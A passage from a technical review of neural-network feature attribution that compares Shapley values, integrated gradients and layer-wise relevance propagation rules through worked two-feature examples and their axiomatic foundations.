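where the sum runs over all groups S that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

For a network the players are the features, and v(S) is the score when the features in S have their actual values and the others have their reference values. In the example with reference (0, 0),

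v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = f(1, 0) = 1, v({2}) = f(0, 0.5) = 0.5, v({1, 2}) = 1

If x₁ arrives first, it adds 1 and x₂ adds nothing. If x₂ arrives first, it adds 0.5 and x₁ adds the remaining 0.5. The averages are

φ₁ = (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 and φ₂ = (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25

The leave-one-out scores, 0.5 and 0, are the increases when each feature is added last. Shapley values also include the increase when each feature is added first, which accounts for the missing half of the score.

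SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is the best-known application of Shapley values to machine learning. Calculating the values exactly requires v(S) for all 2ᵈ sets, so KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, estimates them by weighted regression. It fits numbers φ₀, …, φ_d so that φ₀ + Σ_{i∈S} φᵢ is as close as possible to v(S) on a sample of sets and matches it exactly for the empty set and the full set. Sarpong and Commey include this link between regression and Shapley values among the equivalences between methods that look different. In the example here, the exact matches require φ₀ = 0 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 1, and (1 − φ₁)² + (0.5 − φ₂)² is then smallest at the Shapley values, (0.75, 0.25).

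Even approximate Shapley values can take a lot of computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and Sundararajan and colleagues note that a single random order of the features takes 10,000 evaluations of the network. Integrated gradients require a few hundred gradients for the whole image.

### Two ways of travelling from the reference to the input

Integrated gradients and Shapley values look unrelated, but both add up derivatives along paths. Let γ(t) be any path that starts at x′ and ends at x. The corresponding path method is

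φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt

and it satisfies completeness by the same argument as before. Integrated gradients use the straight line. Each order in a Shapley value is a path along the edges of a box, which changes one feature completely before it starts on the next.

In the example, the gradient is (1, 1) until the path crosses the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 and (0, 0) afterwards. If the path never turns back, the attributions are therefore the coordinates of the point where it crosses. The straight line crosses at (2/3, 1/3). The path that changes x₁ first crosses at (1, 0), and the path that changes x₂ first crosses at (0.5, 0.5), so their average is (0.75, 0.25). Some path produces each split that gives x₁ between 0.5 and 1, and all of these splits satisfy completeness.

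The straight line comes from economics, where it is known as the Aumann–Shapley method, after a 1974 book by Robert Aumann and Shapley. There f is the cost of a project, the features are the participants' demands, and the attributions are their shares of the bill. The method treats every small unit of demand as a separate player. For example, if we divide x₁ into two units of 0.5 and count x₂ as a third unit of 0.5, the three units are interchangeable, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. x₁ therefore gets 2/3 and x₂ gets 1/3, exactly as with integrated gradients. Cutting the units into smaller equal pieces doesn't change this result.

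So the choice between the methods depends partly on whether a feature counts as one player or as many small ones. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with input (1, 3) and reference (0, 0). Integrated gradients attribute the whole score of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line from the reference to the input. Shapley values give 1/2 to each feature, because the score stays at 0 unless both features change. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective".

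Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give an example where one method's result seems more reasonable. For the function x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂, with input (2, 2) and reference (0, 0), the score is 2¹⁰¹. Shapley values divide it equally between the two variables, while integrated gradients give 100/101 of it to x₁, in proportion to the exponents. The methods agree when the score is a linear function. More generally, Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that any method with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom gives a gradient multiplied by x − x′, plus a remainder that depends on how strongly the function curves.

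### What an absent feature means

Shapley values can also use a reference distribution. If absent features take independent uniform values from [0, 1], the values of the four sets become

v(∅) = 5/6, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 7/8, v({1, 2}) = 1

and the Shapley values are

φ₁ = (1/6 + 1/8)/2 = 7/48 and φ₂ = (1/24 + 0)/2 = 1/48

They sum to 1/6, the amount by which the score exceeds its average. x₁ now gets seven times as much as x₂, compared with three times for the zero reference and twice for integrated gradients.

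With dependent features, the choice between independent and conditional draws leads to two versions of v, called marginal and conditional. The conditional version is the expected score given the features that are present:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Sarpong and Commey note that marginal and conditional Shapley values agree only when the features are independent. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, with values spread uniformly over [0, 1], and that the network computes f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. For the input (1, 1), the marginal version gives (0.5, 0), since f never uses x₂. The conditional version gives (0.25, 0.25), because knowing that x₂ = 1 reveals that x₁ = 1. This violates the dummy axiom, since x₂ gets credit even though f doesn't use it.

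Conditional Shapley values have an advantage when someone tampers with the network. Adding 100(x₁ − x₂) to f, which changed the gradients but no score on real data, also changes the marginal Shapley values to (50.5, −50), because these depend on f at inputs where x₁ and x₂ differ. The conditional values stay at (0.25, 0.25). Marginal values are better for finding out which inputs the network's formula uses. But someone who only cares about the network's behaviour on real data has good reason to prefer conditional values, if there are enough data to estimate them.

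### Do the axioms single out integrated gradients?

To justify the straight line, Sundararajan and colleagues first claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance. They then claimed that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Symmetry requires that two features get equal attributions if swapping them never changes f and they have equal values in both the input and the reference. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that averages over several paths, such as Shapley values, can also satisfy all of these axioms.

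Both steps have gaps. The claim about path methods relied on a cost-sharing theorem that Eric Friedman proved in 2004. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, point out that Friedman assumed that costs never fall when demand rises and that shares are never negative. Neither assumption holds for neural networks, whose scores can fall as a feature increases.

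Without these assumptions, a feature can both increase and decrease along a path. In the running example, suppose the path goes once around the unit square, from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and back to (0, 0), before following the straight line to (1, 0.5). On the first side, x₁ raises the score from 0 to 1 and gets an attribution of 1. The score stays at 1 on the next two sides. On the last side, x₂ falls from 1 to 0 and lowers the score from 1 to 0, so it gets −1. Adding the attributions from the straight line gives a total of (5/3, −2/3). This method satisfies all four axioms, yet x₂ gets a negative attribution from a function that never decreases when x₂ increases. Friedman's theorem covers only monotone paths, on which each feature moves in one direction, so it does not cover this method.

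The symmetry step fails for a different reason, which Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas found in 2021. Sundararajan and colleagues tested only the input (1, …, 1) with the reference (0, …, 0), where the axiom requires the straight line. But the axiom requires nothing when the two features have different values. At (1, 0.5), a method could change x₁ first and return (1, 0). It would still preserve symmetry if it used the straight line whenever the two values matched.

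Lundstrom and colleagues repair the first step by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which says that no attribution may be negative if the score never falls while the features move from their reference values towards their actual values. This axiom excludes the trip around the square. They prove that a method satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is a weighted average of monotone path methods. They prove this for functions with continuous derivatives and extend it to ReLU networks, as long as the paths don't run along the kinks.

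Non-decreasing positivity is a sensible requirement for input features but less natural for hidden neurons, whose activations can rise and then fall as the input moves along a straight line. The path through the hidden layer therefore need not be monotone. Lundstrom and colleagues still find such paths useful for dividing credit among neurons. In a photograph with two traffic lights, they removed the 1% of neurons in one layer that contributed most to the attribution of the right-hand light. The network's confidence rose slightly, from 0.981 to 0.996, and the attribution moved to the left-hand light. In this one photograph, the method seems to have found neurons tied to a particular place in the image.

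Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) repair the second step by adding affine scale invariance, which requires that attributions stay the same when units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. In the example, doubling the scale of x₂ turns the input (1, 0.5) into (1, 1), where symmetry requires the straight line. Changing the scale back turns that line into the straight line to (1, 0.5). They prove that, among single monotone paths, only the straight line satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance.

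Shapley values average over many paths and satisfy the same axioms, so only the requirement of a single path excludes them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify this requirement by computational efficiency. Efficiency is a good reason to compute integrated gradients, but it doesn't show that they describe the network better than Shapley values do.

Their other characterisations don't assume a single path. One uses proportionality, which requires the attributions to be proportional to the features' values if f depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero. In the example this leaves only (2/3, 1/3). Proportionality makes sense for investors who pool their money and share the return, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it seems less suited to machine learning.

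Symmetric monotonicity is more general. It requires that if f responds to feature i at most as strongly as a function g responds to feature j, at every point between the reference and the input, then the attribution per unit of change, φᵢ/(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), is no larger for f and i than for g and j. In the example, x₁ and x₂ always have the same derivative, so their attributions per unit must be equal, and completeness again gives (2/3, 1/3). Shapley values give 0.75 per unit to x₁ but only 0.5 to x₂. For smooth functions, integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies symmetric monotonicity, completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom. A slightly modified version of symmetric monotonicity gives the same result for ReLU networks. Another characterisation requires credit for products such as x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂ to be divided in proportion to the exponents, and extends to other smooth functions through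 their Taylor approximations.

Uniqueness has therefore been proven, but each proof relies on an axiom that someone who prefers Shapley values would reject. Equal credit per unit is plausible for pixels, which share a scale, but harder to justify when dividing credit between a patient's age and their blood pressure. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that there is a single best method.

### The reference and the constant-shift test

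These theorems don't determine which reference input to use, and a score near zero is not enough to make one suitable. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that someone could slightly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero, and attributions computed using it as the reference could then reflect the alteration. They therefore also ask for a reference without any signal. A black image and an image of pure noise both qualify, but they prefer black, partly because it can give cleaner pictures of edges. For text, they replace the numbers that represent each word with zeros. The result is not a valid input, but training tends to give unimportant words small numbers, so zero is a natural limit.

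With a black reference, integrated gradients assign zero to every black pixel because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero there, a weakness they share with gradient×input. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes that this happens even when the black regions contribute to the prediction.

Kindermans and colleagues devised a test that makes the problem very clear. Add a constant to every input and adjust the biases in the first layer so that every output stays the same. An explanation of the unchanged prediction should stay the same too. In the running example, suppose that someone records x₁ − 1 instead of x₁. Calling the new number z₁, implementation A becomes

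1 − ReLU(−z₁ − x₂)

where the only change is that the bias in the hidden neuron is 0 instead of 1. The input (1, 0.5) is now recorded as (0, 0.5), and its score is still 1. The gradient is also unchanged. But integrated gradients with a reference of all zeros change from (2/3, 1/3) to (0, 0), because zero in the new units is the old point (1, 0). Gradient×input fails the test as well. At the old point (0.2, 0.3) it changes from (0.2, 0.3) to (−0.8, 0.3).

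Integrated gradients pass the test if we shift the reference along with the data. The old reference (0, 0) becomes (−1, 0), and the attributions are (2/3, 1/3) again, as affine scale invariance requires. The method fails when the reference stays at zero regardless of what zero represents. This matters in practice because image networks often receive pixels with an average colour subtracted, so an all-zero reference is a uniform grey or brown image, not a black one. Shifting the reference doesn't help us choose the original one, though, and the attributions depend just as much on that choice.

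Integrated gradients can also change abruptly with the input. For the function max(x₁, x₂) and reference (0, 0), they give (0.501, 0) at the input (0.501, 0.5) and (0, 0.501) at (0.5, 0.501). The plain gradient jumps in the same way, and averaging along the line does not reduce the jump. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that such jumps can occur in networks with ReLU or maximum functions. They also show that if the gradient changes gradually, the attributions do too, and they give a bound on how fast the attributions can change.

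### Unrealistic inputs

The straight line that integrated gradients follows from a black image to a photograph passes through darkened copies of the photograph. The edge paths behind Shapley values pass through images with some pixels at their actual values and the rest black. A network may never have seen either kind of image in training, so its scores for them may be arbitrary. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that this would cause artefacts in Shapley values, but the concern also applies to their own method, integrated gradients, because very dark photographs are unusual too.

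Using only realistic points along the path doesn't completely solve the problem. In the earlier example, the network is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and the two features are always equal in the data. If we add 100(x₁ − x₂) to f, the integrated gradients along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) change from (1, 0) to (101, −100), even though every point on the line has equal features and is realistic. This happens because the derivatives still measure what would happen if one feature moved without the other.

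Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, tested how stable several explanation methods are when features are duplicated and when the inputs, the model or the data change slightly. The tests covered brain recordings, movement sensors, electricity demand and small photographs. Sengupta and colleagues report that gradient-based and Shapley-based methods were often unstable, while measures of statistical dependence were more stable. But some of those measures describe a whole dataset and don't explain single decisions, so they would be expected to vary less. The test for duplicates is also open to dispute. It deletes the attribution of one copy and compares the rest with the explanation obtained when the feature appears only once. A method that gives each copy half the credit would fail, although an equal split seems reasonable when the network uses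 both. Stability also doesn't guarantee correctness, since a method that returned the same numbers for every input would be perfectly stable. Sengupta and colleagues present their index as a complement to tests of correctness.

### Credit for logically irrelevant features

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang raise a different objection to Shapley values, which is that they can give weight to features that are logically irrelevant to the decision. In this sense a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output. In the running example, x₁ = 1 guarantees a score of 1 whatever x₂ is, while x₂ = 0.5 guarantees nothing. The only minimal set is {x₁}, so x₂ is irrelevant. Its Shapley value is nevertheless 0.25 against zero and 1/48 against the uniform distribution. (Integrated gradients give it even more, 1/3.)

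These numbers are defensible. Although x₂ makes no difference once x₁ is 1, it does raise the score when x₁ is lower, and a Shapley value includes those cases too.

A small example with two yes/no features is harder to defend. Let f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) = 1, f(0, 1) = 0 and f(0, 0) = 4, and let absent features be 0 or 1 with equal probability. At the input (1, 1), x₁ = 1 again guarantees the score and x₂ is irrelevant. The values of the sets are

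v(∅) = 1.5, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 0.5, v({1, 2}) = 1

Adding x₁ first lowers the expected score by 0.5, and adding it last raises the score by 0.5. Its Shapley value is therefore 0, while x₂ gets −0.5. A user who took 0 to mean "unimportant" would discard the only feature that determines the output by itself. The arithmetic is correct and the axioms hold, so the mistake is to read a share of a difference as a measure of relevance. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* shows a related result for complete and linear methods in general, that a zero attribution need not mean the score is insensitive to the feature.

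### Averaged references and other paths

If one reference is arbitrary, an average over many may be less so. Expected gradients, a method that Gabriel Erion and colleagues developed, draw references X′ from the training data and average the integrated gradients:

φᵢ = E[(xᵢ − X′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(X′ + t(x − X′)) dt]

Black pixels can now receive credit, because most of the references aren't black in the same place. Completeness survives in the form that uses the average score of the references, and Lundstrom and colleagues give similar versions of the other axioms. A simpler remedy averages the results for a black and a white image. For the input (1, 0.5), the various choices give:

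| Method | Reference | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (0, 0) | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | average of (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.5 |
| Expected gradients | uniform on the square | 0.127 | 0.039 | 0.167 |
| Shapley values | (0, 0) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Shapley values | uniform on the square | 0.146 | 0.021 | 0.167 |

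x₁ never gets less than x₂, but the sizes vary greatly because the methods divide different amounts. Averaging replaces the choice of a point with the choice of a distribution, which is easier to defend when the training data are a natural comparison group. The individual lines can still pass through unrealistic inputs, since a blend of two photographs is rarely a photograph of anything.

Other researchers change the path. Andrei Kapishnikov and colleagues blame the noise in the maps on erratic gradients that accumulate along the straight line, and their Guided Integrated Gradients method uses a path that reduces this noise. Shawn Xu and colleagues start from a blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpen it, which avoids a black reference. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) also looks for a better path than the straight line.

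A path that adapts to the network can break linearity. It may take a different route for the sum of two networks than for either network alone, and then the attributions for the sum needn't equal the sum of the attributions. The theorems that single out integrated gradients rely on linearity, so they no longer apply. Completeness holds for any path, so a correct total can't show whether the adaptive path is better than the straight one.

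## Layer-wise relevance propagation: passing the output back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs no input other than the one to be explained, unlike integrated gradients and Shapley values. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) describe the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It starts with the output score and passes it back one layer at a time, dividing it among the neurons that produced it, until all of it has reached the input or a bias.

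### The algorithm

Take a neuron k with relevance Rₖ. It passes a share Rⱼ←ₖ to each neuron j that feeds into it. The shares from one neuron must add up to its relevance, and a neuron's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives:

Σⱼ Rⱼ←ₖ = Rₖ and Rⱼ = Σₖ Rⱼ←ₖ

Together these two conditions imply conservation. Bach and colleagues define LRP by such constraints, so many ways of dividing the relevance qualify, including some bad ones. Suppose a neuron adds 3 and −1 to get 2. Dividing its relevance of 2 in proportion to the inputs' absolute sizes gives 1.5 and 0.5. The total is correct, but the input that lowered the sum counts as evidence in favour.

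They therefore divide the relevance in proportion to what each neuron actually contributed. When the network runs, neuron j adds aⱼwⱼₖ to the sum zₖ = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ + bₖ. The basic rule, LRP-0, is

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ

In the example with 3 and −1, the shares are 3 and −1. The whole algorithm is:

1. Run the network on the input and store every activation.
2. Set the relevance of the output neuron to the score, and that of any other output neuron to zero.
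3. Compute the relevance of each neuron in the layer below with the rule.
4. Repeat step 3 until the input layer.

The bias works like one more input, with activation 1 and weight bₖ, and it keeps the share (bₖ/zₖ)·Rₖ. The neurons below then receive

Rₖ · (1 − bₖ/zₖ)

instead of the full Rₖ. At the input (1, 0.5), this matters a lot. In implementation A the hidden neuron is inactive, so the output bias keeps the whole relevance of 1, and the inputs get (0, 0).

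In implementation B, the output is 1.5 − 0.5, so the hidden neurons have relevance 1.5 and −0.5. The first neuron passes (1, 0.5) to the inputs. The second neuron receives contributions of 1 and 0.5 from the inputs and −1 from the bias, which sum to 0.5. Dividing each contribution by this sum and multiplying by the neuron's relevance of −0.5 gives −1 and −0.5 for the inputs and 1 for the bias. In total, the inputs again get (0, 0) and the bias gets 1.

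The second neuron in B passed on −1.5 although it had only −0.5, because 1 − bₖ/zₖ is 3. A bias can therefore add relevance as well as absorb it. Bach and colleagues mention redistributing the bias's share among the neuron's inputs, which would make conservation exact. If we do this in equal parts, B gives (0.5, 0.5). In A, the output bias's relevance of 1 goes to the inactive hidden neuron, whose own sum is −0.5, and the same arithmetic gives (1, 0). Both pairs sum to the score of 1, but the two implementations no longer agree, so we leave the biases their share in the rest of this section.

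### Why LRP-0 equals gradient×input

LRP-0 gave the same result as gradient×input in both implementations, and this is true of every ReLU network. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, prove it by induction and credit earlier proofs to *Not Just a Black Box* and to Kindermans and colleagues. The claim is that every neuron j satisfies

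Rⱼ = aⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ

At the output this is true because the activation is f and its derivative with respect to itself is 1. Now suppose that it is true for every neuron k in some layer. Putting it into the rule gives, for the layer below,

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) · aₖ · ∂f/∂aₖ = aⱼ Σₖ wⱼₖ · (aₖ/zₖ) · ∂f/∂aₖ

For a ReLU neuron, aₖ/zₖ is 1 if zₖ is positive and 0 if it is negative, which is also the derivative of the ReLU. The last sum is therefore the sum backpropagation computes for ∂f/∂aⱼ, so the claim holds for this layer too. At the input, the claim becomes Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

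The same steps give each bias bₖ a share equal to bₖ · ∂f/∂bₖ, so conservation under LRP-0 is the same identity that holds for gradient×input with a bias term.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends using this equality to compute LRP-0 as gradient×input, because the backward pass then contains no fractions and needs no protection against division by zero.

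With other activation functions, the ratio aₖ/zₖ differs from the derivative. For tanh, a smooth S-shaped function through zero, Ancona and colleagues note that the ratio is the average slope between 0 and zₖ, which is still sensible. But the sigmoid, a similar curve that rises from 0 to 1, equals 0.5 at zero. Its ratio is therefore about 50 at zₖ = 0.01 and about −50 at zₖ = −0.01, while its slope is 0.25 at both points. In their experiments on handwritten digits, LRP failed to give meaningful attributions for networks with sigmoid or softplus neurons.

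### Rules that depart from the gradient

On a deep ReLU network, LRP-0 is affected by the erratic gradients described earlier. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues therefore reserve it for simple functions such as the very top layers. The other rules change the proportions to produce steadier maps.

**LRP-ε** adds a small positive number to the size of the denominator:

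Rⱼ = Σₖ aⱼwⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε · sign(zₖ)) · Rₖ

The ε term helps when large contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron adds 10 and −9.99 to get 0.01, LRP-0 multiplies its relevance by 1,000 for one input and by −999 for the other. With ε = 0.1, the factors fall to about 91 and −91. The ε term also absorbs some relevance, with the largest fraction coming from neurons whose totals are close to zero, so the map becomes sparser.

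*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) describes LRP-ε and gradient×input as essentially the same for ReLU networks, which is true for a tiny ε but not for a large one. In implementation B with ε = 0.5, the second hidden neuron loses a larger fraction of its relevance than the first, so their contributions no longer cancel and the inputs get (0.167, 0.083). The biases keep 0.333, and the remaining 0.417 disappears.

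**LRP-αβ** treats positive and negative contributions separately. Write zₖ⁺ for the sum of neuron k's positive contributions and zₖ⁻ for the sum of its negative ones, including the bias in whichever sum it belongs to. Then

Rⱼ = Σₖ (α · (aⱼwⱼₖ)⁺/zₖ⁺ − β · (aⱼwⱼₖ)⁻/zₖ⁻) · Rₖ, with α − β = 1

where⁺ keeps a number if it is positive and⁻ keeps it if it is negative, and both return 0 otherwise. (Bach and colleagues write the rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1, which only reverses the sign of β.) Contributions of opposite sign can no longer cancel in a denominator, so the shares stay bounded without an ε. The two constants also let the user decide how much negative evidence to show. A common choice is α = 2 and β = 1.

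The condition α − β = 1 conserves relevance only at neurons that have both positive and negative contributions. The first hidden neuron in B has no negative contributions, so its β term is 0/0. Software usually adds a tiny number to the denominator, which turns the term into 0. With α = 2 and β = 1, the inputs then get relevance (1.333, 0.667) and the bias gets 1, so the total is 3 although the score is 1. Using α = 1 at that neuron restores the correct total, but the inputs' relevance goes back to (0, 0).

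**The z⁺ rule** sets α = 1 and β = 0, so only positive contributions count:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ)⁺/zₖ⁺ · Rₖ

If the score is positive, no feature can receive negative relevance. This removes the cancellation that makes other maps noisy, but it also means the map can't show any evidence against the class. There may be a more serious problem, since *When Explanations Lie* (2019) found that LRP and most related methods fail a test that randomises the network's weights. The next section covers this test.

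**LRP-γ**, which Samek and colleagues credit to Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, is a compromise. It keeps the negative contributions but enlarges the positive ones by a factor of 1 + γ:

Rⱼ = Σₖ aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) / (Σⱼ aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) + bₖ + γbₖ⁺) · Rₖ

With γ = 0 this is LRP-0, and as γ grows it approaches the z⁺ rule. For B with γ = 1, the contributions to the output become 3 and −0.5, so the hidden neurons get 3/2.5 = 1.2 and −0.5/2.5 = −0.2. The first hidden neuron passes (0.8, 0.4) to the inputs. For the second, the contributions are 2 and 1 from the inputs and −1 from the bias, so the inputs get (−0.2, −0.1) and the bias gets 0.1. In total, the inputs get (0.6, 0.3).

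The rules compare as follows at (1, 0.5):

| Rule | A: inputs | A: biases | B: inputs | B: biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) | 1 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.5 | (0, 0) | 0.667 | (0.167, 0.083) | 0.333 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (0, 0) | 1 | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.1 |
| z⁺ | (0, 0) | 1 | (0.667, 0.333) | 0 |

In B, the z⁺ rule assigns the inputs the same relevance as integrated gradients with a zero reference, because the first hidden neuron receives all the relevance and divides it in proportion to x₁ and x₂. In A, no rule assigns the inputs any relevance.

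Each of these rules takes about as much computation as one gradient. For the z⁺ rule, Montavon and colleagues split the computation for each layer into four steps: compute zₖ⁺ with the negative weights set to zero, divide Rₖ by it, pass the quotients back through the same weights, and multiply by aⱼ. Their code also sets the biases to zero, so all the relevance goes to the neurons below, provided at least one of them contributes positively.

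### Which rule at which depth

The usual advice for image networks is to use different rules for different layers. These networks typically have many convolutional layers, whose neurons each take input from a small patch, followed by a few fully connected layers near the output. Samek and colleagues recommend LRP-ε for the fully connected layers and the topmost convolutions, and LRP-γ or LRP-αβ for the convolutions closer to the input. They argue that after many nonlinear layers it is hard to tell whether an individual pixel had a positive or a negative effect. LRP-γ and LRP-αβ favour positive contributions, which spreads the relevance over a group of pixels instead. The first layer needs its own rule because pixel values, unlike ReLU activations, can be negative.

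*Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of microscope images, followed this pattern, using LRP-ε with ε = 1 in the fully connected layer and LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers. An ε of 1 has a considerable effect if the sums in the fully connected layer are also around 1.

Other layers need separate treatment. Max-pooling outputs the largest of several activations, and the usual rule gives that activation all the relevance. Batch normalisation rescales a neuron's sum by constants fixed in training, so users first merge it into the neighbouring layer. Networks that read text one word at a time often multiply a signal by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the signal gets through. Samek and colleagues favour giving all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. In tests on standard networks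 of this kind, this did clearly better than dividing the relevance equally or in proportion to the two values.

Montavon and colleagues earlier gave different advice. They recommended the z⁺ rule in all hidden layers, and α = 2 with β = 1 if the maps are too diffuse or the user needs negative evidence. The better choice also depended on the network, as α = 2 with β = 1 worked well for CaffeNet, while the z⁺ rule was more stable for the deeper GoogleNet. They also give advice on designing and training the network, such as using few fully connected layers and forcing the biases to be zero or negative, but this doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing network.

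Both groups suggest trying several rules and keeping the one that scores best on a measure of explanation quality, such as a removal test. This is reasonable for a particular application, but comparing LRP with a method that has no adjustable settings is unfair if the researchers used the same test to choose the LRP rules.

### Early uses

Bach and colleagues applied LRP to neural networks and to an older type of image classifier that counts small visual patterns. In photographs, blue sky seemed to count in favour of the aeroplane class, while the plane's tail consistently received negative relevance. For cats, fur texture received positive relevance, but so did wood and plaster with a similar texture and colour. Both findings suggest that the classifier had learned shortcuts, although they come from a few example images.

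Summing the relevance over regions makes such observations measurable. For the 20 categories of the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, Samek and colleagues divided the relevance outside an object's bounding box by the relevance inside it. For aeroplanes and sheep, most of the relevance of a neural network's prediction was inside the box. The network seems to have relied less on the sky around aeroplanes than the older classifier did, though the two studies used different photographs. For chairs and sofas, much more of the relevance was outside the box, which suggests that the network used the rest of the room. The ratio depends on the LRP rule, since each rule distributes relevance differently.

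In a later experiment in their chapter, Samek and colleagues trained a network to answer questions about computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes, and it answered 93.3% of the test questions correctly. For each of about 150,000 validation questions, they recorded the three words each method ranked as most relevant. In questions about whether objects have the same shape, LRP selected the word "shape" 5,534 times, compared with 3,001 for leave-one-out scores. Gradient×input most often selected "object", "the" and "thing", about 2,400 to 2,600 times each. The difference was smaller for questions about colour, where all three methods selected "color" most often (11,858 times for LRP, 12,506 for leave-one-out scores and 9,473 for gradient×input).

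LRP used ε = 0.001 on the question. On a ReLU network, this would give nearly the same result as gradient×input, but the part that reads the question has gates and smooth activation functions, which LRP handles differently. The results favour LRP if the network relied on the word "shape". That is plausible for such an accurate network, but the word counts don't prove it.

### Same function, different explanation

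Implementations A and B compute the same score everywhere on the unit square, but the z⁺ rule assigns the inputs relevances of (0, 0) in one and (2/3, 1/3) in the other. The z⁺ rule therefore violates implementation invariance, as do LRP-ε and LRP-γ.

Bach and colleagues use the wiring because they want LRP to "reflect the messages passed during classification time", and A and B pass different messages. In B the first hidden neuron carries 1.5 from the inputs to the output, while in A the hidden neuron is inactive and the output comes entirely from a constant. An explanation meant to describe how the network computed its score should be able to distinguish the two.

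The relevance of the hidden neurons is also useful in itself. Montavon and colleagues note that keeping only the relevance that flows through a chosen neuron separates parts of an explanation that would otherwise overlap. Samek and colleagues report that the z⁺ rule works well for pruning, which removes the less important parts of a network to make it smaller. The effect of removing a neuron depends on how the network is wired. At (1, 0.5), removing the hidden neuron from A changes nothing, but removing the second hidden neuron from B raises the output from 1 to 1.5.

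But the defence is much weaker when the question is about the input features. A patient who wants to know which blood value led to a diagnosis is asking about x₁ and x₂, and A and B respond identically to every change in them. Montavon and colleagues themselves aim for a functional understanding of the model's behaviour rather than an account of its inner workings. By that standard, A and B should have the same explanation.

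One could blame implementation A, which has two positive biases, contrary to their recommendation. But the problem also occurs in networks without any biases. For positive inputs, the function max(x₁, x₂) is equal to each of these:

- x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- ½ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ½ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ½ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

At (0.6, 0.4) the score is 0.6, and the z⁺ rule gives (0.6, 0) for the first network, (0.2, 0.4) for the second and (0.4, 0.2) for the third. In the second network, the smaller feature gets twice the credit of the larger one. Montavon and colleagues use the third network to show that the rule's attributions change smoothly where x₁ and x₂ are equal, while the gradient jumps. This is an advantage of the rule, but it holds for the other two networks as well, so it doesn't help us decide which of the three explanations to believe.

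Someone could also exploit the dependence on wiring. They could add two neurons to implementation A that both compute ReLU(x₂) and have output weights of 100 and −100. The two cancel exactly, so the output stays the same for every input. At (1, 0.5), the positive contributions to the output are then 1 from the bias and 50 from the first new neuron, so the z⁺ rule gives x₂ a relevance of 50/51, or about 0.98. This relevance reflects a signal that passes through the network without affecting the score. Training is unlikely to produce such an exact pair by accident, but partial cancellation is common enough to occur even in B, where the two hidden neurons cancel each other's response once the sum exceeds 1.

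LRP's users don't regard every detail of the computation as meaningful either. They usually merge batch normalisation layers into neighbouring layers so that the rules work properly, which changes the network's structure but not the function it computes. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2023) treats the violation of implementation invariance as a problem to solve, and studies how to rewrite networks into a standard form before explaining them. This makes explanations comparable between networks that differ only in such structural details. It would not settle the choice between the three versions of the maximum function unless the standard form also specified one of them, and the attributions would then depend on that choice.

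On ReLU networks, LRP-0 avoids the dispute because it depends only on the derivatives of the score, as long as the biases keep their share of the relevance. But it also brings back two problems that the other rules were meant to remove, noise and zero attributions where the score is flat.

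## Where the propagation rules come from, and when they ignore the network

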